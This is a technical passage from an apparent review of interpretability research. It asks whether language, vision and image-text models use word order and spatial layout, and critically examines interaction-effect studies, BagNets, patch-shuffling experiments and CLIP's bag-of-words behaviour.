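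*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models using representational similarity analysis, which measures how far sentences that have similar internal representations in one model also have similar ones in the other. Alignment was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when one received the original words in scrambled order, about the same as the 0.21 for plain word lists.

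The effect of scrambling grew with depth. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases matched the originals more closely and scrambled sentences less closely. "Bag of words" may be a fair description of the early layers, but not of the network as a whole. As with any random shuffle, though, some of the drop may be a reaction to garbled text.

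### Weak interactions between distant words

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) computed interaction effects, which none of the studies above did. They used the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT. For each pair, they compared the model's output with both tokens present, with only one of them masked, and with both masked, and averaged over many selections of the other tokens. A revised version appeared in July 2025 as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*.

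Both versions report that interactions between two tokens weaken as the tokens get further apart, and as the pair gets further from the token the model is predicting. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat more distant context "as a bag of words rather than as complex syntactic relations". Weak interactions alone don't justify this inference, because a token's independent contribution can still depend on its position.

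Other details in the 2025 version also cast doubt on the inference. The distances run only from one to six tokens, and over that range the average interaction in GPT-2 appears to fall by less than a quarter, from about 0.62 to about 0.48, so even pairs six tokens apart interact substantially.

The claim about distant context has better support from a 2018 experiment that Singhvi and colleagues cite, in which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues found that shuffling distant words had little effect on next-word prediction. But they studied LSTMs, an older type of network, and "distant" meant more than about 50 tokens back. Singhvi and colleagues cut their inputs to 50 tokens in the first version and 20 in the second, so none of their words would count as distant. A direct test would shuffle only the tokens five or more places back and measure the change in GPT-2's predictions. Whitammer and colleagues'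 experiment also moves the nearest tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those farther back.

The index also cannot show whether rearranging a sentence reverses the sign of an effect, because it combines the interactions for all possible output tokens into one length, which is never negative. If rearranging the sentence changed an effect from +2 to −2 for every output token, the index would stay the same.

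The syntax results are less stable than the distance results. Singhvi and colleagues measured syntactic distance by counting the grammatical links between two words in a parse of the sentence, and compared only pairs with the same positional distances. They concluded in the 2024 version of the paper that BERT's interactions follow syntax more closely than GPT-2's, but concluded the reverse in the 2025 version. In the later version, the significant correlations for GPT-2 range from −0.05 to −0.09. The negative sign means that grammatically closer words interact more, as expected, but a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank.

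Words in idioms such as "close call" interacted more than words in phrases such as "near miss", where each word keeps its usual meaning. This held in both models and for words the same distance apart. The index therefore reflects something about meaning, but a model that ignores word order could produce the same result if it gave the pair "close" and "call" a special weight.

### The same question in a different template

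*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* provides the most direct evidence about whether the weights of AND and OR interactions are fixed. The paper keeps its multiple-choice questions the same and slightly changes the template around them. The interaction effects always explain the log odds of the correct answer, even when the model's choice changes.

Qin and colleagues sorted the important interactions by how much their effects changed between two templates. When the model's answer changed, about 50% of the effects reversed sign, and 42.6% to 47.4% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and approximate size. Most effects were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. In the individual cases that the paper plots, 60% to 80% were unstable.

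The 50% of signs that differed is what chance would produce if positive and negative effects are about equally common and the two templates yield unrelated explanations. So when the answer changed, the sign of an effect under one template gave almost no information about its sign under the other.

A linear bag-of-words model whose output is the score could not behave this way. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" would add or subtract a constant, which would appear in the score of the fully masked input. Every word in the question would keep its weight, and every larger set would still have an effect of zero. A model that processes the question and the template separately and adds the results could not behave this way either.

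Log odds complicate this argument, because the correct answer competes with the others. Suppose a word always adds 1 to the logit of A and 2 to the logit of B. One template adds 5 to B and the other adds 5 to C, and all other logits are 0:

| Template | Log odds of A, word masked | Log odds of A, word present | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to B | −5.01 | −6.00 | −0.99 |
| Adds 5 to C | −5.01 | −4.05 | +0.96 |

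The word mainly helps A's strongest competitor under the first template and A under the second, so its effect reverses sign even though its weights are fixed. It would take a large coincidence for this to explain half of all important effects in 50 models, but it could explain some of them. Recomputing the effects with the difference between two logits would rule this out.

The experiment also does not test word order. The question's words stay in the same sequence, and a network that ignores word order could still respond differently to different templates. For example, the word "NOT" might add 1 to the score if "Answers" occurs anywhere in the prompt and subtract 1 if "ANSWERS" does. Its effect would then reverse between templates, even though rearranging the words in either prompt would not change the score.

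### A reordering experiment without separate results

Qin and colleagues' check on Dolly-15k came close to a word-order test. One instruction asks the model which characters in a list are bald or balding. The original begins "Identify from the following list characters from The X-Files". The reordered version begins "From The X-Files, identify characters" and moves "from the following list" to the end. Both versions contain the same words, and apart from word order they differ only in a comma and capitalization. The researchers then computed AND and OR effects for phrases such as "X-Files", "following list" and "bald or balding".

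However, the paper presents these results only together with those for paraphrases. It doesn't report how much reordering alone changed the effects, or whether reordering changed them more than a new template did. Separating the reordered prompts from the paraphrases might answer this without any new runs. But because the two instructions mean the same thing, the comparison would show sensitivity to order but not whether the model uses order to work out who did what.

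### How much of the instability comes from the method

Some of the changes that Qin and colleagues measured may come from the way they calculated the effects. Fitting AND and OR interactions together can give different effects even for an unchanged prompt. Qin and colleagues compare different templates but don't repeat the fit on the same template, so their results don't show how much of the change would have occurred with the same template.

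They also rescale the effects separately for each prompt. They subtract the smallest absolute effect from each effect's absolute value, divide by the range, and restore the sign. The largest effect therefore always has a size of 1. Take two positive effects, and suppose the smallest effect in each prompt is zero:

| | First template | Second template | First, rescaled | Second, rescaled | Measured change (0 to 2) |
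|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect A | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.86 |

Because the measure rescales effects, it shows no change in Effect A, which fell by 60%, and shows Effect B, which stayed the same, as having more than doubled. But rescaling can't reverse an effect's sign, so it can't account for the roughly 50% of effects that changed sign.

Numerical error is a more plausible explanation for those, at least in large sets. Qin and colleagues ran the models in float16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of about 0.016. Rounding a logit in this range gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. Their example question has 13 input variables, and the plain AND effect of all 13 combines 8,192 scores, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.4. Errors earlier in the network would add to this.

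Rounding error could explain one of the paper's main findings. Interactions among many words were the least stable, and fine-tuning, greater model size and worked examples in the prompt mostly stabilised interactions among few words. Qin and colleagues conclude that stable interactions among many words are difficult for models to learn. But if rounding error dominates these interactions, they would remain unstable however well the model had learned.

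Still, the method probably doesn't explain all of the change. All 50 models went through the same procedure, and the average change fell steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.68 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 for the one with 72 billion. Models with more stable interactions also tended to give the same answer across templates, and comparing answers doesn't require any fitting. Templates therefore probably do change the weights, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Repeating each fit on an unchanged prompt, and using only AND interactions, would show how much less.

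### When unchanged effects are correct

If rearranging a sentence leaves its exact AND effects unchanged, the network's scores on all the masked states are also unchanged, so the network itself is insensitive to the rearrangement. Small changes in interaction effects therefore don't necessarily mean that the explanation fails to capture the sentence's structure.

The film-review classifiers are a plausible example. They kept 97.8% of their correct labels when two nouns were swapped, presumably because most reviews contain words that reveal the verdict in any order. If a classifier's scores on the masked states were equally stable, an accurate explanation of it would resemble a bag of words rather than show a rich grammatical structure.

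Interaction methods can also recover grammar when a network uses it. Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema tested this in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) by training models to classify strings from artificial languages until they made no mistakes. Because the researchers had written the grammars, they knew which rules the models had to learn. Some interaction methods recovered those rules, but only under specific configurations, so a method may fail to find structure that a model has learned.

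## Testing spatial arrangement in images

The word-order test also works on images, with patches in place of words. For example, a column of three patches might show an eye at the top, a mouth in the middle and plain skin at the bottom. A toy scorer returns 1 if a visible eye is above a visible mouth, and 0 otherwise. The eye and mouth each score 0 alone but 1 together, so the pair has an AND effect of 1. If the analyst swaps the eye and the mouth, every masked state scores 0, so the pair's AND effect is 0.

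By contrast, a scorer that adds 1 for each visible striped patch gives the same score however the patches are arranged. Each striped patch has an effect of 1 wherever it is placed, and no set of two or more patches has any further effect. A scorer that returns 1 when an eye and a mouth are both visible anywhere in the image also doesn't depend on arrangement.

Swapping the patches is not the only useful edit. Moving both down by one place keeps the eye above the mouth but changes where each of them is. The effect of the pair under three rules is:

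| Rule for a score of 1 | Eye above mouth | Eye and mouth swapped | Both moved down one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye above mouth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eye in the top place, mouth anywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eye and mouth anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No published study seems to have rearranged the patches of an image and recomputed its AND and OR effects. Researchers have built a network that largely ignores layout, which would make a good control for this test.

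### BagNets

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, a modern version of the bag of visual features. BagNets are modified from ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose layers combine features from neighbouring positions, so that its last features depend on much of the image. BagNets replace most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, which don't combine features across positions. Each of the last features then depends only on a small square window 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

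For every window, a BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each category. The network then averages the evidence over all windows:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} g_c(x_p)$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the logit of category $c$, $x_p$ is the part of the image inside window $p$, and $M$ is the number of windows. The average does not depend on the windows' positions in the image.

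On ImageNet, BagNets with 33-pixel windows included the correct category among their top five predictions for 87.6% of images, although each window covers only about 2% of the image. With 17-pixel windows they reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. The best older bag-of-features systems had reached about 75%. BagNets often relied on unexpected parts of the image. For example, they recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the angler holding it.

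Brendel and Bethge then compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNets and DenseNet, which were standard in the 2010s. The results are dated, but the experimental designs are still useful.

Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on scrambled images. They used texture synthesis, which generates a new image with similar overall feature statistics but a different layout, because cutting up a picture would also change what the network's overlapping windows contain. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images hard to recognise. But texture synthesis was developed with a VGG network's features, so it preserves exactly what such a network measures. Brendel and Bethge note that it doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets.

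In the other experiment, the researchers looked for interactions between distant parts of an image. They divided each picture into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, masking about a quarter of the picture. They compared the fall in the logit when they masked these squares together with the sum of the falls from masking each square separately. In a BagNet the two numbers are equal if the squares are far enough apart.

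Interaction effects show what this comparison measures. If $A$ is the set of masked squares, the separate falls count each interaction once for every member it has in $A$, while the joint fall counts it only once. The difference is

$$\sum_{S:\,|S \cap A| \geq 2} (|S \cap A| - 1)\, I(S|x)$$

VGG-16 showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart, and the deeper networks showed more. Brendel and Bethge correlated the fall in the class score when parts were masked together with the sum of the falls when each was masked alone. Positive and negative effects can cancel in that sum, and the correlation would be perfect even if the joint fall were always half the sum. The experiment tests only whether a network adds up evidence from separate parts, not whether it ignores where those parts are.

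### A BagNet's interaction effects

A BagNet's logit is the average of the evidence from many windows. An AND effect is a signed sum of scores, so the logit's effect for a set of patches is the average of the windows' effects. If a window doesn't overlap one of the patches, masking that patch leaves the window's evidence unchanged, so the plus and minus terms cancel and the window's effect is zero. A set can therefore have a nonzero effect only if a single window overlaps every patch in it.

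Suppose the analyst divides a 224-pixel image into a four-by-four grid of 56-pixel patches. A 33-pixel window can overlap at most four of them, where their corners meet. Of the 65,535 non-empty sets, only 103 can have an effect:

| Patches in the set | Number of sets | Sets that can have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 120 | 42 |
| 3 | 560 | 36 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 9 |
| 5 or more | 63,019 | 0 |

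This makes a BagNet a control with a known answer. If the analyst's code finds an interaction between opposite corners of the image, and rounding can't explain it, the code or the masking is wrong. For this test, the score has to be a raw logit or the difference between two logits, not log odds.

Swapping patches can change a BagNet's output because some of its windows cross the boundaries between patches. On this grid, about 75% of 33-pixel windows cross a boundary, compared with about 21% of 9-pixel windows. A patch can also lose influence when it moves to a corner, because fewer windows cover the edge of the image.

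The analyst can create a control that completely ignores spatial arrangement by running a BagNet on each 56-pixel patch separately and averaging the logits. Every set of two or more patches then has an interaction effect of zero, and moving a patch does not change the average.

### Swapping patches without adding seams

To test an ordinary classifier, the analyst computes the AND effects of the patches before and after swapping two of them, then compares the two sets of effects patch for patch, using the same distance measure and noise checks as for words. With 16 patches, computing the effects for sets of up to three patches takes 697 masked images per arrangement, compared with 65,536 for sets of every size. The analyst should mask the image itself rather than blocks of features inside the network, and use the same baseline colour everywhere.

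Unlike moving a word, moving an image patch creates artificial edges, or seams, because its colours and contours no longer match those of its new neighbours. A network could respond to these seams rather than to the new layout.

AND effects partly avoid this problem. The effect of a pair depends on only four images: one with everything masked, two with one patch visible, and one with both visible. If the two patches don't touch in either arrangement, none of these images contains a seam between them. Each patch is surrounded by the baseline colour, so its surroundings stay the same after the swap unless it moves to or from the edge of the image. A change in the effect of a non-touching pair therefore can't come from a mismatch between the two patches. The same is true of larger sets in which no two patches touch.

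For sets of touching patches, the analyst needs a control that creates seams without moving anything. Cutting out a patch and pasting it back in the same place gives the original image, so the cuts have to be visible. Thin grey lines along the patch boundaries are one option, and turning each patch in place is another:

| First image | Second image | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original with grey lines | Visible cuts |
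| Original with grey lines | Two patches swapped, with the same lines | Layout, including contours that crossed the cuts |
| Original | Each patch turned in place | Contours and the direction of each patch, but not its position |

If the grey lines alone change the effects as much as the swap does, the result is not evidence that the network uses layout.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, divided 800 ImageNet pictures into six-by-six grids and measured how much of the original edge structure remained after two edits. On a scale where the original scores 1, shuffling the patches left 0.18 and rotating each patch in place left 0.29. Most of the damage to the edges therefore occurred even when every patch stayed where it was, which is a reason to take the seams between patches seriously.

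The simplest way to avoid seams is to place objects on a plain background, with the same colour along every patch edge. The analyst can then swap objects or move a whole object.

### How classifiers respond to rearranged images

Burgert and colleagues also measured how well people and networks recognised shuffled pictures from 16 broad categories. The results are shares of the accuracy on the original pictures:

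| | Shuffled in a 3×3 grid | Shuffled in a 6×6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% |

People can see that a picture has been shuffled, but they still recognised almost everything in the 3×3 version. Stable accuracy therefore shows only that a classifier can usually identify the category without the layout, not that it ignores layout. The sharp fall in accuracy from the 3×3 to the 6×6 grid is also hard to interpret. The 6×6 patches are half as wide and the seams are two and a half times as long in total, so the fall combines the effects of lost layout and broken local shapes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that block-like artefacts may affect the results. Training methods that cut out parts of images may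 also have prepared some networks for this kind of damage.

A better test uses pictures whose correct category depends on how their pieces are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A classifier passes a pair only if it recognises both objects. With nine possible categories, random guessing would pass about 1.2% of pairs. A classifier that ignores arrangement would fail every pair, because it gives both pictures the same answer.

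| Network | First guess correct on ImageNet | Both objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

SigLIP and the ordinary vision transformer have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but very different results on the rearranged pieces, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses layout.

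The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. The pictures imitate black paintings on a grey background, so a network might fail because it doesn't recognise the style, and one mistake makes the whole pair count as wrong. But a high score shows that the network's output, and therefore at least one AND effect, depends on the arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues take the low BagNet scores as evidence that networks can't solve the task from the seams between pieces. The scores rule out clues that fit inside a 33-pixel window, but not long contours that continue across a seam. Their other experiment is more informative. DINOv2's score fell sharply when they let each patch exchange information only with patches at most two steps away, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Letting each patch exchange information only with patches farther away made little difference.

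These pictures would work well in an interaction test, but they need some preparation. Doshi and colleagues cropped them from 256 to 224 pixels, which trims the outer pieces, so a piece that moves from the edge to the middle shows more of the picture than before. Shrinking the whole picture instead of cropping it avoids this. The paper mentions rotating pieces in one passage, but its formal definition only includes moving them. If any pieces are rotated, the two pictures don't contain the same input variables.

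Other studies instead train networks on shuffled pictures, which tests how well they can learn without the layout. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers to identify which image generator had made a picture. Accuracy was 99.43% when 32-pixel patches were shuffled in both training and testing, and 92.49% with 8-pixel patches. So the patches contain nearly all the information needed for this task, but a classifier trained on intact pictures might still use their layout. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) reports that several detectors of AI-generated images got worse or failed to learn when trained on shuffled pictures, whereas one based on CLIP did not. The effect of removing layout during training evidently varies with the task and the network.

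### Convolutional networks, transformers and point clouds

How to design the test depends on how the network represents position. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so moving a whole object often has little effect on the output if the object stays away from the edges. Swapping parts of the object can still have a large effect, because later layers combine features from wider areas. Many of these networks process the image in steps of several pixels, so patches should move by a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the network may respond differently to the same patch only because the patch lines up differently with the steps.

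A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, called tokens, and exchanges information among them. Like BERT, it needs information about each token's position. The test is clean if each patch contains only whole tokens. In a 224-pixel image, a four-by-four grid of patches works for 14-pixel tokens but not for 16-pixel tokens, because each patch would be three and a half tokens wide. A seven-by-seven grid works for 16-pixel tokens.

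*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that classifiers use the position of image tokens. The study examined four transformers that add a position vector to each token at the start. About 20 internal features encoded the token's row or column. Exchanging these features among the tokens, without changing the image, reduced ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points.

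This result does not necessarily conflict with the shuffling experiment, in which the transformer lost only 7% of its accuracy with a 3×3 grid. A network can depend on the layout within an object's parts and still tolerate a rearrangement of the parts. The nine large pieces in that experiment kept most neighbouring tokens together, and the task had 16 categories instead of 1,000.

Newer transformers often use rotary encoding, which represents the offset between two tokens each time they exchange information. Mannes and colleagues found that these models derive absolute position from the edge of the image. A simple classifier could predict a border token's row or column with 95 to 100% accuracy, but only 14 to 56% for interior tokens. An analyst should therefore swap interior patches with other interior patches.

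With either design, an analyst can build a control that ignores arrangement but still has many interactions. In a model with position vectors, the analyst makes the same change as in the BERT control, and in a rotary model, the analyst switches off every rotation. When Mannes and colleagues did the latter in four models, their classifiers could no longer identify rows or columns better than chance.

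In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) took two overlapping crops of the same picture, so that the same pixels appeared at different positions, and compared the representations of the individual tokens for those pixels. At the smallest offset, the similarity was 0.68 for CLIP and DINOv2, but above 0.99 for BEiT, which encodes relative position.

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to position alone, but the crops also contain different material at their edges, and tokens exchange information with that material. Giving matching pixels the same position raised CLIP's similarity to 0.92, but DINOv2's only to 0.74. Shi and colleagues state that this correction helped every model, but in their table SigLIP2 gets worse at the two larger offsets. For an interaction test, moving a patch within the same image is cleaner than cropping, because the total content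 stays the same.

Point clouds differ from both text and images because each point consists of its coordinates. A program stores the points as a list, and PointNet's output depends on their coordinates but not on their order in the list. Shuffling the list should therefore leave PointNet's interaction effects unchanged, which makes it a useful check. A test of spatial arrangement has to change the coordinates, for example by swapping the positions of a motorbike's seat and front wheel. The analyst should move each part without turning or stretching it, and use the same masking point for both arrangements. No published study seems to have run this test on interaction effects.

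### Image-text models

The phrase "bag of words" is now especially common in criticism of image-text models. The best known of these models is CLIP, which converts an image and a caption separately into vectors and scores the pair by how closely the vectors point in the same direction.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP pictures of two objects, each with two captions that differed only in which object had which attribute. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the wrong caption would be "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose the right caption 50 to 56% of the time on three sets of artificial images, where guessing would give 50%. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-like models also do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, which pairs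 two images with two captions made from the same words.

CLIP could be sensitive to word order and still have chance accuracy, if its scores changed with the order but were higher for the wrong caption half the time. An order-blind model would also be at chance, but because it would give both captions exactly the same score. The word-order test would distinguish these two cases, and would probably show that CLIP is sensitive to order.

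Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour or other attribute from CLIP's vectors, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Accuracy was 95 to 99% for images and 99 to 100% for captions. This is good evidence that CLIP's caption vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object.

Comparing this result with guessing, which would be right 12 to 25% of the time, makes it look stronger than it is. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained versions of CLIP to recognise only which attributes were present, not which object had them. The same kind of classifier still reached 66% on images and 85% on captions with these versions. The real CLIP does better, but on captions its margin over them is 15 percentage points, compared with 88 over guessing.

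They then trained a single linear transformation of the caption vectors, without changing CLIP. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to 94–97%. The vectors therefore already contained most of the necessary information, and the problem is mainly in how CLIP compares images and captions. Training CLIP itself can also help. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains of 14.4% on a test of relations between objects and 21.9% on a test of word order.

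Whether the bag-of-words label applies thus depends on which score the analyst chooses to explain. Accurate explanations could show weak or misdirected effects of word order for CLIP's similarity score, but strong and correct effects for a classifier trained on CLIP's caption vectors.

### Explaining the match between words and patches

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies interactions to CLIP and SigLIP with a method called FIxLIP. Words and image patches are both input variables, and the score is the similarity between the masked image and the masked caption. FIxLIP assigns a number to each variable and each pair of variables, choosing the numbers that best match the scores of randomly masked inputs. Because the model processes images and captions separately, pairing 1,000 masked images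 with 1,000 masked captions gives a million scores.

FIxLIP uses only pairs, but these pairs include contributions from larger sets. If each variable stays visible with probability $q$, the number for the pair $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = \sum_{S \supseteq \{i,j\}} q^{|S|-2}\, I(S|x)$$

For the caption "an orange square and a blue triangle", an explanation needs at least three variables to show that "orange" belongs to the square: the words "orange" and "square" and the patch with the square. If that set of three had an effect of 1 and $q$ were 0.5, FIxLIP would add 0.5 to each of the set's three pairs. Swapping the colours in the caption could then change the values for the pairs, but those values wouldn't show which set caused the change.

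Baniecki and colleagues test FIxLIP by combining four ImageNet pictures into one and naming several of the objects in the caption. An explanation scores well if it links each object's name positively to the patches showing that object and not to other patches. With four objects, methods that rate words and patches individually scored between 0.28 and 0.37, while FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86.

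This shows that pairs are needed to explain how CLIP matches words to objects, but it doesn't test word order or layout. A scorer could add 1 for every visible word whose object is also visible anywhere in the picture. Its output wouldn't depend on word order or patch arrangement, but an accurate explanation of it would still get a perfect score of 1.

The analyst could test layout by moving the four pictures around and recomputing the pairs. To test word order, the analyst could reorder the caption and reuse the vectors for the masked images, so only the captions would need new runs. The caption's meaning should depend on word order, as in "a cat to the left of a dog".

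Similarity depends on the direction of a vector and not its length. A model that represents a caption by adding up a vector for each word ignores word order, but the correction for length makes the words appear to interact. As with log odds, such interactions don't show that the model combines words in a meaningful way.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) extends FIxLIP to a medical image-text model and uses a parser to form phrases. Treating a phrase as a single input variable would hide the order of the words inside it.

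### The weak middle of the interaction curve

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly two input variables interact when different numbers of other variables are visible. Interactions were strong when very few or nearly all of the others were visible, and weak when about half were. This pattern, which might seem to concern layout, appeared in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models and point-cloud networks.

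The paper calls the number of other visible variables the "order" of the interaction. This is neither the size of an AND interaction nor the order in which anything is arranged. For two variables $i$ and $j$, the interaction with $m$ others visible is

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|T|=m}\left[v(x_{T \cup \{i,j\}}) - v(x_{T \cup \{i\}}) - v(x_{T \cup \{j\}}) + v(x_T)\right]$$

where $T$ is a set of $m$ other variables and the average covers all such sets.

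This curve can't show whether a network uses layout. For example, one eye-and-mouth scorer requires the eye to be above the mouth, while the other accepts them anywhere. In the upright picture, the interaction between eye and mouth is 1 for both scorers, whatever else is visible, so their curves are identical even though only the second scorer ignores layout.

A weak middle can also appear without any learning. The other variables can be all hidden or all visible in only one way each, but half of them can be visible in many ways. The formula averages over all these combinations before measuring the strength, so positive and negative values cancel most in the middle. If the scores of the masked states were random numbers, the interactions among 12 variables would be about 16 times weaker in the middle than at the ends. The shape of the curve alone is therefore not strong evidence for Deng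 and colleagues' proposal that networks find these middle interactions harder to learn, though the proposal may be true. The curve also gives no information about layout.

Deng and colleagues also trained networks to favour interactions with few, some or many other variables visible, and tested them on images masked either in randomly scattered places or only around the outside. Networks that favoured interactions with many visible variables did much better when the centre was intact, which the researchers interpret as greater use of global structure.

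However, neither kind of masking rearranges parts of the image. An intact centre preserves the object's local details as well as its layout, so even a BagNet would probably do better on those images than on ones with scattered masks. Testing the same networks on images with swapped patches would show whether the ones that favour large contexts depend more on arrangement.

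## Combining interactions from many inputs

An interaction effect describes a network's behaviour on one input. To describe the network as a whole, researchers combine effects from many inputs, but they must first decide when interactions in different inputs count as the same. That decision can discard word order even if every individual explanation depends on word order.

The loss is easiest to see with single words. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) explains a classifier that detects spam among Amazon reviews. A word at a given position is an "anchor" if the classifier's prediction nearly always stays the same when that word is kept in place and other words are changed at random. A common way to summarise many reviews is to score each word by the share of its occurrences that were anchors. "Christmas" was one of the words that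 contributed most to a prediction of spam. If it were always an anchor at the start of a review and never anywhere else, its summary score would still be a single number. The individual explanations include position, but the summary has only one weight per word, like a linear bag-of-words model.

### Three ways to match {not, bad}

Interactions can be matched by word set, by word sequence regardless of exact place, or by exact position. The toy network, in which "good" adds 1, "bad" subtracts 1 and "not" flips the word right after it, shows what each choice keeps. Its three words have six possible orders:

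| Text | Effect of {not, bad} | Word sequence | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, not bad | 2 | "not" before "bad" | "not" 2nd, "bad" 3rd |
| not bad, good | 2 | "not" before "bad" | "not" 1st, "bad" 2nd |
| not good, bad | 0 | "not" before "bad" | "not" 1st, "bad" 3rd |
| bad, not good | 0 | "bad" before "not" | "bad" 1st, "not" 2nd |
| good, bad, not | 0 | "bad" before "not" | "bad" 2nd, "not" 3rd |
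| bad, good, not | 0 | "bad" before "not" | "bad" 1st, "not" 3rd |

Matching by word set groups all six effects together, and their average of 0.67 is wrong for every text. Matching by sequence gives an average of 1.33 when "not" comes first and 0 when "bad" does. The 1.33 still averages different effects, because the effect in this network also depends on the two words being adjacent. The six effects have a variance of 8/9. Sequence accounts for half of it, and the difference between "not bad" and "not good, bad" accounts for the other half.

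Matching by exact position gets every effect right, but it treats "not bad" at the start of a text and "not bad" at the end as unrelated. It also needs many examples, because two different words can occupy 56 combinations of positions in an eight-word text.

Matching AND effects by exact position also makes them perfectly stable by construction, whether or not the network is trained, as long as the analyst can mask every word and keeps the baseline value and text length the same. This stability is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything. Stability under word-set matching would be informative, because it would mean that word positions made no difference.

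### Named parts of faces and motorbikes

Li and Zhang used stability to test whether interactions are more than a mathematical transformation of the network's scores. They trained networks on two tables of data, three sets of images and a set of point clouds, and made three comparisons:

| What they compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, same network | Share of an input's important sets found among the 30 to 100 most frequent ones | More than 60–80% |
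| Different networks, same input | Share of one network's important sets that were also important in the other | 50–95%, against less than 5% for random sets |
| Signs across inputs | Share of a set's important effects that had its more common sign | Usually above 80% on average |

Agreement between the networks rose from the bottom to the top of its range as Li and Zhang kept only the first network's largest effects.

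They also trained networks on data with random labels or added noise. The effects still added up to the scores, as they must, but fewer sets recurred across inputs and the signs became less consistent. This is good evidence that the recurring sets reflect something the networks learned, and it answers much of the question they posed.

The sign result slightly overstates how consistent the signs are, because a set that is important in only one input automatically scores 100%, and one that is important in two inputs scores 75% on average even if its signs are random. Li and Zhang labelled the parts of only 20 bird pictures and 50 faces, so some sets probably had few examples, although the average reduces this effect by giving frequent sets more weight.

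None of these comparisons tests word order, since none of the data is text. One table contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, with the nine squares of the board as input variables. Li and Zhang therefore matched sets of squares by exact position, regardless of the marks on them. For this analysis they used only boards on which X had won with the middle row, so the winning marks were always in the same place.

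Zhang, Ren and Lou repeated the comparison between inputs on faces and motorbikes, using nine parts labelled by people as the input variables for each object. For a network that detects eyeglasses, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the important ones in an average face. For PointNet, they covered 68.7% of those in an average motorbike. Nine parts form 511 non-empty sets, each with an AND and an OR effect, so 100 interactions are about a tenth of the total. This much coverage is therefore unlikely to be chance. But Zhang, Ren and Lou apparently built each dictionary from the same objects they used to measure its coverage, which would make the percentages somewhat too high for new objects.

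The variable names include some information about position. "Left eye" and "right eye" are separate variables, as are "front wheel" and "back wheel", so these dictionaries keep more information than a count of eyes and wheels would. They still can't show whether the network uses the layout of the parts, because in ordinary photographs the mouth is always below the nose.

Coverage also ignores the size and sign of an effect. In the toy network, the important sets in "good, not bad" are {good}, {bad} and {not, bad}, and those in "bad, not good" are {good}, {bad} and {not, good}. A dictionary of these four sets covers 100% of the important interactions in both texts, even though the network scores one at +2 and the other at −2. High coverage therefore shows that the same sets recur across texts, but it doesn't show that their weights stay the same.

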